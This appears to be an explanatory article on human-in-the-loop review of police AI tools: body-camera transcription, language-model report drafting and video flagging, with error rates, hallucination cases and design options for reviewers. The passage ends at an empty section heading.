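# Human-in-the-loop design for police AI: transcription, report drafting and video labeling

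## What a human in the loop means in police AI

Police forces in the United States and Britain use artificial intelligence to transcribe audio from officers' cameras, draft reports and witness statements, label video, and flag officers' conduct for supervisors. Nearly all of them promise that a person checks the result before anyone acts on it, an arrangement usually called a "human in the loop". Under judicial advice in Britain, a real human must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output, according to Luck, in *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*. Those words cover a wide range of checks, from comparing a draft with the video line by line to signing the foot of a page.

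### From the camera to the court

On November 12, 2026, police in Gilbert, Arizona, answered a domestic disturbance call about a woman who was reportedly breaking things inside a home. A body-worn camera on an officer's uniform recorded the sound and video. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model used the transcript to draft a narrative report for an officer to edit.

In Gilbert, the officer must first review and verify the draft, and a supervisor then reviews the report for content and accuracy. In this case, the officer also added a signed statement that the review had taken place and that the report was accurate. The case then went before a court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, who had to decide whether the narrative showed probable cause. This US legal standard for an arrest requires facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. ABC15's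 *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanor allegations but not for felony assault. According to the narrative, there had been no specific threats.

Prosecutors also read the report when they decide on charges, and it remains influential for years. Officers rely on it when they testify about an incident they only partly remember, and investigators study it when someone accuses an officer of misconduct, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Most cases never reach a trial, where someone might play the video. As Fradella and White (2026) point out in *AI is writing police reports*, nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to resolve the case. If the officer and the sergeant miss a false sentence, there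 may well be no later reader who has a reason to doubt it.

The same recording can also go to the officer's superiors. Software searches the transcript for keywords, phrases or sentiments, such as profanity or a threat of force, and labels the recording. Some labels are flags, which mark a recording, person or event for human attention. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* describes supervisors who receive the flagged recordings and decide what to do, such as retraining the officer. Serious matters can go on to a disciplinary board. Here the supervisor should check the software's output, and the officer suffers the consequences if nobody does.

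### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

A human is in the loop when an AI output has no effect until a person reviews it and accepts, changes or rejects it. The AI-drafted report is the standard police example, since it has no effect until the officer signs it.

A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Police examples are rarer. *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (Seacrest and Snider, 2025) reports that some companies are testing services that monitor an officer's live camera feed and send prompts, such as a reminder of a department procedure. Nobody approves the prompt before it goes out, though the officer can ignore it. The weakness of this arrangement is that the officer can reject a bad prompt only after hearing it, possibly in a tense moment.

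Under full automation, the system acts without a person reviewing or watching each action. For example, some cameras start recording automatically when an officer switches on the cruiser's lights or activates a Taser. This feature is more simple electronics than AI, and it solved the problem of officers forgetting to press the record button, which happened often in the early years.

One product can occupy two of these positions at once. Suppose software flags 20 recordings out of 1,000 and a supervisor looks at those 20. There is a human in the loop for the flagged recordings, but the other 980 go into storage without anyone deciding that they should. The process is fully automatic for those 980, even if the department calls it human-in-the-loop.

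### The machinery and the main products

The first US pilot of body-worn cameras began in 2012. After a police officer shot Michael Brown in 2014, the Obama administration announced $75 million to expand their use. Seacrest and Snider write that nearly half of all US law enforcement agencies had a program by 2016. A camera's lens and microphone can pick up more or less than the officer noticed.

Automatic speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. It uses the sound and the surrounding words to estimate the most probable wording, so it works best on clear speech similar to the speech it was trained on. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, it is less reliable for people who speak with accents or in African-American Vernacular.

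A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow others. Given a transcript and an instruction, it writes a narrative one piece at a time, and the English stays fluent even where the transcript lacks a needed fact. Content that the recording doesn't support is called a hallucination. In a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University, described in the same memo, researchers told a system that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility and gave no reason. The system wrote that the victim had refused transport. A reader could easily miss this error, because refusal is an ordinary reason for not going.

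Four products come up again and again:

- Draft One, from the camera maker Axon, writes a report narrative from body-camera audio alone. Axon's own list of questions and answers names GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, as the basis.
- Truleo, from a Chicago startup of the same name, also works from audio. It transcribes recordings, flags unprofessional behavior for supervisors and drafts reports. Its report-writing tool, Field Notes, runs on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to the COPS Office of the US Justice Department.
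- Code Four, which two MIT dropouts founded, drafts reports and redacts video, and it uses details from the picture as well as the sound.
- ADA (Anathem Digital Assistant), on trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England, writes witness statements from the audio of video calls between officers and victims of domestic abuse. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied its first version.

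When a tool works only from audio, a human has to supply any relevant details that nobody said aloud. ADA uses nothing from the picture, even though the officer and the victim can see each other on the call. If the victim has a bruise, somebody must mention it or the officer must type it in afterwards. One Hertfordshire officer began telling the victim "I can see you've got a bruise" and asking how it happened. Draft One has the same limitation. Police in Essex ran it on 20 historic cases and found no hallucinations, but the drafts left out exhibit references and details of victims and witnesses that nobody had spoken, according to the Essex Data Ethics Committee's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026).

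Audio can be misleading as well as incomplete. In Heber City, Utah, Draft One produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Sims relates in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer* that the officer who edited the draft caught the error. Video analysis might have helped by showing a television in the room, but Sims adds that its accuracy in police reports remains to be seen.

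In June 2026, police in England and Wales paused the use of AI for court statements because of worries about accuracy (IBTimes UK, *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, 2026). In *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, Thorne (2026) adds a concern about provenance, or where a statement's content came from. As of that month, the Essex tests of Draft One had used only officers' own material and had not involved live cases.

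### Why forces want the tools

Paperwork is the first reason. In one survey cited in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, 62% of US officers spent more than two hours a day on reports and 14% spent more than four. Many departments cannot fill their vacancies, so saving an officer an hour of typing matters a good deal to a chief. Vendors such as Truleo and Axon have claimed that AI cuts the time spent on reports by 80% to 90%. In *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the British Home Office expects PoliceAI, a new national center with £75 million of public money, to free 6 million police hours a year by 2028, the equivalent of 3,000 officers.

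The evidence so far is much weaker than these promises. Testers in an Essex and Kent major crime unit estimated their own saving at 90% compared with reviewing footage by hand. Ian Adams, lead researcher on a University of South Carolina study of Draft One, told WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that the study found no saving on reports because officers had to verify the drafts and correct mistakes.

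The other reason is the volume of footage. Axon alone held more than 100 petabytes of video as of 2023, which the Policing Project puts at more than 5,000 years of viewing, or about 44 million hours. Watching it once at normal speed would take about 22,000 people a full year, at 2,000 hours each. Seacrest and Snider note that reviewing an hour of footage takes well over an hour because the reviewer has to pause, rewind and take notes. A working group in Virginia estimated in 2018 that processing the footage would require one extra salaried post for every 75 cameras, costing about $6.4 million a year in total.

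No department has staff on that scale, so most footage sits in storage unwatched. Supervisors who do random audits typically watch a handful of videos a month. Otherwise, people watch footage after an arrest or a complaint, or when a case is going to trial. This weakens the original case for the cameras, that recording every encounter would make the police more accountable. It is also the best argument for automatic flags, even though machine review is imperfect, because most recordings have no realistic prospect of being reviewed otherwise.

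### Five conditions for a check that can change the outcome

Both reasons pull against the human check. A force buys the tool to save people's time, and a proper check spends it. Whether the person in the loop can still make a difference depends on five conditions, which are a working test and not a legal standard:

1. The reviewer can see the source, meaning the recording itself and not only text made from it.
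2. The reviewer knows the subject well enough to notice what is wrong or missing.
3. The reviewer has time to compare the two.
4. The reviewer has the authority to reject the output, and not just to tidy it.
5. The review leaves a record that someone else can look up later.

In an Australian test of Draft One, cited by Fradella and White, the draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened a woman's life. On the footage, the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that". An officer caught the error while trying the tool on an old file. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so a reviewer needs the recording or a memory of the conversation to notice the mistake. Axon offers a view that puts the draft next to the footage and the transcript, which makes the source easy to check, but an officer still has to play the footage.

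It is harder to ensure that reviewers know the subject. The Hertfordshire officers whom Walley and Glasspoole-Bird interviewed agreed that only experienced colleagues should use ADA, because an officer must know which facts prove an offence to notice when a statement lacks one. One officer suggested a minimum of two years' service. But LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* covers a report by the London Assembly member Marina Ahmad, who warns that new officers may never learn to spot a tool's mistakes if AI takes over the work that used to teach them that judgment. She proposes that they keep doing some of that work by hand.

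Officers may spend less time checking drafts even when nobody sets a time limit. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, describes how an officer might check the first few drafts against notes and video, but barely read the next after dozens of good ones. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss what it leaves out, instead of checking. A Hertfordshire interviewee also worried that if the checks faded away, the process would become "wholly automated" and the force would be breaking the law.

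An officer's authority over an AI draft depends on habit as well as rules. In Dearborn Heights, Michigan, officers don't have to use Draft One, and officers in Hertfordshire could rewrite an ADA statement from scratch if they thought they would do it better. Neither freedom means much if a supervisor treats a rejected draft as wasted time.

At minimum, the record contains a name and a date. A full audit trail would store what the system produced, who changed it and when. As of June 2026, Essex and Kent did not keep the AI drafts, though they were working with Axon to change that. Without the draft, nobody can tell afterwards whether an officer corrected errors in it or didn't read it at all.

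A signature alone can meet this last condition and none of the others. A sergeant who has just transferred from traffic might have thirty domestic-abuse reports to approve before the shift ends. The sergeant has never investigated such a case, has two minutes for each report, opens the narratives but not the videos, and knows that the chief wants the software to pay for itself. If the sergeant signs all thirty, the department will have thirty records of human review, even though none of the reviews could have changed anything.

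The real sign-offs from Arizona are hardly more informative. The Gilbert officer stated that they had reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believed it to be accurate. An officer could sign that statement after checking every line against the video or after only scrolling through the report. Fenzel gave the narrative limited weight because it included so little information about how much the AI had contributed. In a drunk-driving case the same month, a trooper disclosed in the paperwork that Truleo had helped and stated that every fact came from the officer's own account, but that original account was not in the file. Fenzel could not tell which parts of the narrative the trooper had written, found no probable cause, and released the suspect.

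## Turning recorded speech into text

Police AI relies on transcripts for almost everything else it does with recordings, including drafting reports, flagging keywords and preparing witness statements. An officer who checks a draft only against the transcript will repeat its errors. Software produces the transcript in several steps, and street audio causes different problems at each step.

### From sound to a labeled transcript

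The software first has to find the speech. A camera on a uniform also picks up wind, traffic, sirens, barking dogs and the click of handcuffs. A program called a voice activity detector estimates the likelihood of speech at each moment and passes on only the stretches that seem to contain it. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, measured this step on eight clips. Their detector missed about 23% of the speech, and about 16% of what it passed on was not speech. Only four of the clips came from body cameras. Most of the others came from easier settings, such as a television studio and the British Parliament, so results may well be worse on an ordinary night shift.

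When the detector misses a sentence, the later steps never receive it, so the transcript omits it without marking the gap.

When Vishnoi and colleagues ran the audio through a noise filter, it sounded clearer to people, but the software made more transcription errors. They attribute this to the filter also altering fine details of the sound that the software relies on. Their system therefore uses the filtered audio only to tell speakers apart, and transcribes a copy with little changed except the volume. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) also reports only a weak relationship between audio quality and transcription errors. So a reviewer can't assume that a clear-sounding recording has a good transcript.

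Next the software turns each stretch of speech into words. Most of the published tests on police audio use Whisper, a free speech recognition model from OpenAI, which handles up to 30 seconds at a time. Such software picks the most probable wording, so it tends to replace unfamiliar expressions with familiar ones. Police use many unfamiliar expressions. Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, mention radio codes such as "10-52" and "Signal 13", and the verb "Mirandize", which means reading suspects their rights. In their tests, Whisper turned "on North Ammon Road headed south" into "on Am south", and "They just wrecked at the roundabout" into "They just the the". The first error is harder to spot, and a tired reader might miss it.

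The officer's radio adds the voices of people who aren't at the scene. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Axon's own engineers list radio chatter, vehicles and bystanders among the sources of noise. They add that when several people speak, especially at once, the software can attribute part of one person's speech to another.

That mistake happens in the next step, which engineers call diarization. The software compares the voices and groups together the stretches that seem to come from one person. The system that Vishnoi and colleagues built then assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch overlaps it most in time. If a suspect and an officer shout over each other, a word can overlap both speakers' stretches. In their test, the system assigned about 90% of the words to the right speaker. At that rate, it would assign about 150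 words to the wrong speaker in a 1,500-word conversation.

Even 90% may be less impressive than it sounds. If an officer does 80% of the talking at a traffic stop, a program that labeled every word "officer" would score 80% without telling the speakers apart.

The errors probably aren't spread evenly either. In *Towards AI-Driven Policing*, Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues (2025) worked with footage from Rochester, New York. Their software often captured the officer's speech reliably, because the microphone is close to the officer, but had more trouble with civilians. In recordings longer than about half an hour, it often began to confuse or switch speakers later on, and their average video ran for an hour and a half. The software is therefore more likely to get a suspect's denial wrong than an officer's question, particularly late in a long encounter.

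The software also has to add punctuation, either as it recognizes the words or in a separate pass. Wrong punctuation can change the meaning, because speakers convey a lot by tone. For example, an officer might say "You hit him" and a woman might answer, in disbelief, "I hit him?" If the software ends her reply with a period instead of a question mark, her answer reads as a confession even though every word is correct.

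### What the word error rate counts

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate. They compare it with a careful human transcript and count the substitutions (S), where the software wrote a wrong word, the deletions (D), where it left a word out, and the insertions (I), where it added a word that nobody said. They then divide by the number of words actually spoken (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

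Vishnoi and colleagues counted 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions against a 484-word reference transcript. The total of 157 errors gives a word error rate of 32.4%. Because insertions count as errors, a very bad transcript can have an error rate above 100%.

The formula gives every word the same weight. Suppose a witness speaks 200 words to an officer, including the sentence "I did not see him hit her." If the software drops the "not" and gets everything else right, its error rate is only 0.5%, but in the transcript the witness claims to have seen an assault. Another program that keeps the "not" and makes 20 harmless errors, such as writing "yeah" for "yes" or leaving out an "um", has an error rate of 10%, even though a court should prefer its transcript.

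Some errors don't affect the score. It normally doesn't account for who spoke, so a transcript that swapped the officer and suspect labels on every line could still score a perfect 0%. Researchers often ignore punctuation too. Senthil and Fokoué, for example, removed it from the human transcripts before comparing, so the woman's accidental confession would not count as an error.

Calculating a transcript's error rate requires a correct version to compare it with, which the reviewing officer doesn't have, so the rate for that recording is unknown. At best, the officer has an average from other people's recordings. An average of 5% would mean about ten errors in a 200-word transcript, but it doesn't show which words are wrong.

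### Error rates on police audio

Published tests on police recordings give much higher rates than 5%. The largest recent test, by Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), used radio rather than body-camera audio. *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* compared transcripts from three models with human transcripts of 25,893 Baltimore police radio recordings.

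| Test | Audio | Software | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molloy and colleagues | Baltimore police radio | Whisper large-v2 | 48.2% |
| | | Whisper large-v3 | 60.1% |
| | | Qwen-asr-1.7B | 67.5% |
| Vishnoi and colleagues | Eight clips, four from body cameras | WhisperX (uses Whisper large-v3) | 32.4% |
| Senthil and Fokoué | Six body-camera videos | Whisper base, untuned | 61.9% |
| | | Whisper base, tuned on police audio | 37.3% |

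No single row is strong evidence on its own. Radio messages are short, and Molloy and colleagues averaged the rates of the individual recordings, so a badly transcribed three-word reply counts as much as a long message. The figure from Vishnoi and colleagues comes from a few minutes of speech. Senthil and Fokoué used one of the smaller versions of Whisper.

Still, a newer model may not fix the problem. In the Baltimore results, Whisper large-v3 did worse than the older large-v2, and the Qwen model came last despite scoring among the best on general speech benchmarks. A police force has to test a product on its own recordings to know how well it works on them.

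The Baltimore errors also followed a pattern. Whisper wrote "10", "4" and "9", which are parts of common radio codes, far less often than officers said them. It also missed "adam", which stands for the letter A. A keyword search can't find a word that the software never wrote, so the searches that matter most to police may be the least reliable. Molloy and colleagues tested a way to correct for this. They had human transcripts of all the recordings but used only 20% of them, treating the rest as untranscribed. They then used the differences between human and software counts in that 20% to adjust the software's counts overall. The software alone gave statistically valid estimates for 43.0% of their 259 police keywords, and the correction raised this to 56.2%. This helps a researcher count burglary calls across a city, but it can't restore a word missing from the transcript of a defendant's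 recording.

Tuning the software on police audio looks more promising for individual recordings. Senthil and Fokoué trained a small add-on to Whisper, equal to 0.3% of the model's size, on 42 body-camera videos, and the error rate fell by about two fifths. The tuned version transcribed "North Ammon Road" correctly, but its error rate was still 37.3%, or more than one error for every three words.

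They also report 37.8% for routine traffic stops and 78.9% for crash scenes. These figures can't belong to the tuned model, since its average is lower than both, and they probably describe an untuned version. The contrast is still believable, because Srbinovska and colleagues found that transcripts got worse with shouting and chaos. The ACLU of North Dakota, a civil liberties group, also cites customer reports that Axon's product does worse with pursuits, traffic accidents and long interviews. The software works best on calm traffic stops, where an error usually matters least.

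All of these tests used openly available models, and commercial products may do better. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) reported that, as of June 2025, there were no independent evaluations that could show whether they do. Much of the public evidence on the products comes from the officers who use them.

A randomized trial of Truleo in Arizona covers the state's Department of Public Safety and the police of Apache Junction and Casa Grande. Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology* lists outcomes that include stops, arrests, use of force and officers' opinions of the tool, but not the accuracy of the transcripts.

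In Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, Michael White, one of the trial's leaders, gave an early report that the two city departments had fitted Truleo into daily work almost seamlessly. Arnold Ventures funded the research and discloses that it has also supported Truleo. A tool that fits smoothly into the routine can still make transcription errors. Truleo rates officers' professionalism by what they say, so if it attributes a suspect's insult to the officer, the insult could count against the officer.

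Officers in Lafayette complained about errors in Form One, a newer Axon product that fills in forms. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes emails that Forbes obtained after a seven-month trial. The product made mistakes with names and car plates even when someone had stated them clearly on the footage. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. One wrong character in a plate counts as a single error but can identify somebody else's car.

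### Dialects, invented sentences and other languages

Speech recognition systems have long transcribed some people's speech less accurately than others'. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues used systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft to transcribe interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had more trouble with pronunciation and rhythm than with unusual words.

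Having a person transcribe the recording doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Taylor Jones and colleagues played recorded sentences of African American English to court reporters in Philadelphia, who transcribed only about 60% of them fully correctly. A reviewer who doesn't know the dialect may well change an accurate transcript into a wrong one.

*Careless Whisper* (2024), also by Koenecke and colleagues, examined text that Whisper made up. About 1% of the transcripts tested contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and nearly 40% of these inventions were harmful in some way, such as by introducing violence. Long pauses made inventions more likely, which is worrying for body cameras because they record many minutes of an officer walking, driving or waiting.

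Newer systems take some precautions, such as using a voice activity detector to remove much of the silence before the model receives the audio. Vishnoi and colleagues also had Whisper transcribe each stretch without using the preceding text, because errors from a noisy stretch had sometimes spread into the next. Neither measure rules out errors. Srbinovska and colleagues fed Whisper separated voices in short chunks and still found an average of more than 450 repeated lines per transcript across 20 transcripts, which they treat as a likely sign that the software was looping.

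Axon says its studies of Draft One found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in completeness, consistency or the severity of word choice, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. The company promised a more detailed report in April 2024, but the Park Record could not find one for its article *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Whether the 2020 gap has closed on police audio is an open question.

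AI reports can leave out speakers of other languages entirely. The COPS Office describes a case in which a victim had dealt with someone who spoke no English, and the AI report included the victim's words but none of the other person's. Some departments now use live translation through the body camera. In Heber City, Utah, an officer taps the camera twice, and it translates aloud between a driver's Spanish and the officer's English, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026). The police chief there says that investigations and interviews still require professional translators. At the roadside, though, neither person may know enough of the other's language to notice a mistake, and both act on the translation immediately.

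### The frog in Heber City

The most famous error in this field also comes from Heber City, where background audio from *The Princess and the Frog* led to a draft saying that an officer had turned into a frog. The officer editing the draft caught the mistake. Sergeant Rick Keel gave this explanation in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, and national outlets repeated it, including Axios in *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026).

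The details are less certain than the retellings suggest. Sims names Draft One as the tool, but FOX 13 News doesn't say which tool wrote the line, and the department was testing both Draft One and Code Four. Park Record reports an earlier version, which the Heber City chief, Parker Sever, told the city council in late October 2025. He had heard about a frog report through his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan. In that version, the report also included a magic book that granted wishes, and the film was something like *Harry Potter*. Heber City's own trial began only in November, and FOX 13 News ran its story on December 19, according to Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog*. The two accounts may describe separate incidents, or one incident whose location changed in the retelling.

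Either way, a film was playing and its dialogue ended up in a police report as fact. The speech recognition may have worked perfectly, since transcribing every line of the film correctly would give a word error rate of 0%. But the software handled the television like any other voice and treated the dialogue as part of the encounter.

The officer could easily catch the error about an officer turning into a frog because it described something impossible. Dialogue from a television crime drama would be much harder to catch. If a character shouts "He's got a gun" while two officers stand in the hallway, the line fits the scene, and an officer who was busy at the time may not remember who said it.

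Keel said the episode taught the department the importance of correcting AI reports, but the department remained willing to use them. A traffic stop staged for FOX 13 News produced a fairly normal draft that still needed corrections. By May 2026, Sever told KPCW that the AI's reports were better than what his officers used to write. KPCW notes that Heber City is one of its financial supporters.

### Reading a transcript changes what people hear

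Playing the recording is the obvious way to correct all these errors, but when the audio is unclear, it works much less well if the listener has already read the transcript.

Helen Fraser, an Australian linguist, has studied for years how a transcript can change what listeners hear. For *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there* (2018), she used a secret recording from a murder case. The police transcript contained the words "at the start we made a pact". Listeners who had only the audio did not hear that phrase, but many of them did once they had seen the police version. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (2011), Fraser, Stevenson and Marks found a similar effect with a disputed phrase in an emergency call, and listeners had difficulty disregarding the suggestion afterwards.

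A transcript can make listeners hear words that aren't in the recording, an effect psychologists call priming. People constantly use what they expect to hear to fill in what they can't make out, which is why they can hold a conversation in a noisy bar. When a transcript supplies the expectation, hearing its words feels the same as hearing words that are really there.

Fraser's listeners read transcripts written by people, not software, and the recordings were very poor. But there is little reason to think a suggested wording would affect listeners differently if it came from software. Software may even be particularly likely to mislead them, since it produces wording that is plausible and close to the sound.

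In a hypothetical case, an officer checks a muffled line in which the suspect said "I never had it" but the transcript reads "I've already had it". The officer reads the transcript while playing the audio, honestly hears the transcript's version and approves it. A sergeant then reads the same transcript, plays the same three seconds and agrees. The file now contains two human confirmations that both came from the same wrong text.

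The listener should play the passage and write down what they hear, noting anything they can't make out, before looking at the transcript. If the two versions differ, the report should mark the passage as uncertain. Someone who reads the transcript first can't ignore it when they listen. An officer who was at the scene can more easily recognize names and voices, but also has expectations about what was said. If a charge depends on a phrase, it's better to have someone listen to it who has read neither the transcript nor the report.

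These steps aren't necessary for every minute of footage. When the audio is clear, a transcript mostly helps, and listening twice to an officer explaining a parking ticket would waste the time the software was supposed to save.

### Designing the screen for the reviewer

Vendors and researchers have several ways to make a transcript easier to check, and they catch different errors.

The simplest way to help reviewers check a transcript is to link the text to the audio. Software such as WhisperX, an extension of Whisper, works out when each word begins and ends. In an example from the paper by Vishnoi and colleagues, the word "vehicle" runs from 8.10 to 8.55 seconds. A reviewer can quickly check a word by clicking on it to hear it, without searching through an hour of video, but still has to decide which words to check. People click on words that look odd, so they can miss a mistake in a sentence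 that reads naturally, such as "I did see him hit her." Reviewers can also see the text while the audio plays, so the link doesn't stop the text from priming what they hear.

Another approach is to mark the words that the software is least sure of. "Vehicle" in the same example has a confidence score of 0.91 out of 1. *Confides* (2024) presents a system for intelligence analysts that displays such scores visually, and argues that ordinary transcription services rarely highlight possible errors. The marks direct attention to places that a reader would otherwise skim. But the software can give a wrong word a high score, and a reviewer may assume that every unmarked word is correct, which would worsen automation bias. Also, only words in the transcript have scores, so the marks can't reveal an omission such as the missing "not".

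The third option is to make the reviewer listen to certain passages before the software accepts the sign-off. A force could choose passages by their legal importance, such as admissions, denials, threats, consent to a search, names and plates, rather than by how confident the software is in its transcription. This is the only one of the three options that would reliably bring an officer to the missing "not", provided that the officer listens instead of letting the audio play while looking at a phone. The added time may be modest. Eight passages of 20 seconds, each played twice, take a little over five minutes.

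Mandatory listening can miss a denial if software picks the passages by searching the transcript, because the search won't find words that the transcript left out. The officer should therefore be able to add passages from memory, and the software could also list every stretch where it detected a voice but produced no words.

The three designs work best together. For key passages, the screen would hide the software's transcript until the officer has typed what they hear, then show both versions side by side. For other passages, links and confidence marks are probably enough. The officer's version should go into the file with the software's original so that a defense lawyer can see where they differ. These steps check only the transcript, and the language model that writes the report can still add errors.

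## Turning a transcript into a signed police report

Even a perfect transcript can lead to a false report. A language model still has to turn the conversation into a narrative, and an officer then has to decide whether to swear to it. Most of the public evidence on these two steps concerns Axon's Draft One.

### From upload to signature

After an incident, the officer turns off the camera and the recording uploads. The officer enters a few basic facts, such as the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. Draft One sends OpenAI's language model these facts, the transcript and instructions that Axon wrote, and the model produces a narrative. In its April 2024 launch statement, Axon promised a draft within five minutes of the incident's end.

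*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of a police report's narrative. It opens with the date, the time and the officer's identity, continues with the background, the officer's actions and the suspect's reactions, and gives the basis for suspicion or probable cause. The officer should check that basis most carefully, because it depends on what the officer noticed and concluded at the time, which the model can only infer from what people said aloud.

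Axon says Draft One can also merge several recordings into one narrative. If the recordings come from different officers' cameras, the officer who signs the report may be vouching for a conversation they did not hear.

The draft has blanks that the officer must fill in. It can also contain false statements that the software inserts to test whether the officer reads the draft. When police in Warren, Michigan, demonstrated the tool to WXYZ, the draft cleared the main suspect because of "a convincing alibi involving a time loop". Officers must find and delete these statements, which some of them call "Easter eggs".

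After editing the draft, the officer acknowledges that AI helped write the report and confirms under oath that it is accurate. According to Popular Science's *Cops are using AI software to write police reports*, the report then goes through another round of human review. In Gilbert, Arizona, a supervisor does this review.

The time loop is a weak test because an officer can spot it by skimming, without opening the video or remembering much about the incident. A planted error that changed the suspect's left hand to the right would be much harder to find and would test whether the officer had checked the facts. But an officer who missed it would put a believable falsehood into an official record. Axon therefore has a good reason to keep its planted errors silly, although catching one can only show that the officer read the page.

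The supervisor usually wasn't at the scene and sees only the finished text. Adams and colleagues suggest that AI could save time at this step, because supervisors may find fewer reasons to send back a well-written report. However, a muddled paragraph can be a clue that the officer wasn't sure what happened, and supervisors lose that clue if software makes every report read smoothly. According to the digital rights group EFF, it is often impossible by this stage to tell which sentences came from the AI and which from the officer.

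### Safeguards that an agency can relax

Draft One's default settings limit it to minor incidents and exclude felonies and cases with an arrest. According to Police1, an agency can allow more types of cases once it has some experience with the tool, and the software then enforces the agency's chosen policy.

Agencies differ widely in which cases they let officers use AI to draft reports for. A pilot in Fresno, California, covered only misdemeanors, and the deputy chief described the draft as "nothing more than a template", according to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) found that police in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, could use AI drafting for any type of case. In Canada, rdnewsnow's *Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports* (2026) describes a test covering cases from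 traffic tickets to serious offences, but not major crimes such as murder.

An agency can also set a minimum share of the narrative that the officer has to write. In Warren, it is 10%, or 50 words of a 500-word narrative. Warren's police commissioner, Eric Hawkins, told WXYZ it was fair to say that the AI does most of the writing, but pointed out that officers still have to attest to the result.

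The percentage of a draft that an officer edits is a poor measure of how carefully the officer checked it. An officer could reach a 10% minimum by rewording the opening paragraph without looking at the footage. An officer who compared the whole draft with the video and found it correct would still have to pad it with extra words before the software accepted it.

Phoenix is piloting these safeguards from October 1 to December 31, 2026. The pilot covers patrol officers in one precinct, the Family Investigations Bureau and an assaults unit, so it includes cases well beyond minor incidents. City Councilwoman Ann O'Brien, who pushed for the pilot, told ABC15 that every draft contains an error the officer must find before signing. She believes this prevents officers from approving drafts without checking them.

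The department will track overtime and report-writing time for both patrol officers and investigators. For patrol, it will also track response times, calls answered, arrests and how often officers activate their cameras. For investigators, it will also track case outcomes. None of these measures shows whether the reports are accurate. To check accuracy, the department could count how often officers correct the drafts, or compare a sample of signed reports with the footage. Even the time measures will be hard to interpret, because response times also depend on staffing and the season. Comparing the results with those of a similar precinct without the software would help.

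### What a microphone can't pick up

Suppose an officer stops a man, and the man moves his hand toward his waistband. The officer draws a gun and says "Don't move." Nobody mentions the hand or the gun. A draft made from the audio may correctly report the order but leave out the reason for it and the most serious thing the officer did, which was to draw the gun. The narrative will still read smoothly, so anyone who wasn't there could easily miss the gap.

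Such gaps matter most when police use force, because the legal question is largely what the officer perceived. Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, said at a conference that Police1 covered in October 2026, "The language model was not there, only the officer was." Analyzing the video could identify the gun and perhaps the hand movement. Axon experimented with video analysis and then shelved it, according to Murphy and O'Brien. Even perfect video analysis couldn't show whether the officer saw the hand move, or what the officer thought the movement meant.

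Officers can fill some of these gaps by talking more. Before a trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams and colleagues had officers watch a 17-minute training video, which taught them to say clearly what they were doing and seeing and to record a full spoken summary on camera. Earlier testing had shown that this made drafts more accurate and detailed.

Officers in Hertfordshire use the ADA tool to take witness statements over video calls. One officer asked questions in the order of the finished statement, which reduced the editing later. In interviews with Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, colleagues worried that this approach could become "quite robotic" and that witnesses would disclose less.

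Speaking for the recorder can also introduce errors into the report. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", the draft may present that as fact, even if the man was only scratching his side. The report will then match the audio, but only because both contain the officer's remark.

The model can also misreport what people actually said. In the Australian test, a woman said "no threats or anything like that," but Draft One wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had earlier threatened her life. Fradella and White take the test from an October 2026 report by Australia's ABC News.

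This is worse than a dropped "no", because the draft also added details to the threats she had denied. The error could have come from the transcript, the language model or both. A hidden firearm and death threats often appear in the same story, which may be why the model put them together. Anyone deciding on arrest or pretrial release would take such a history very seriously. The officer who caught the error was trying out the tool, and probably had more time and was more suspicious than an officer at the end of a shift.

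### The Manchester trial

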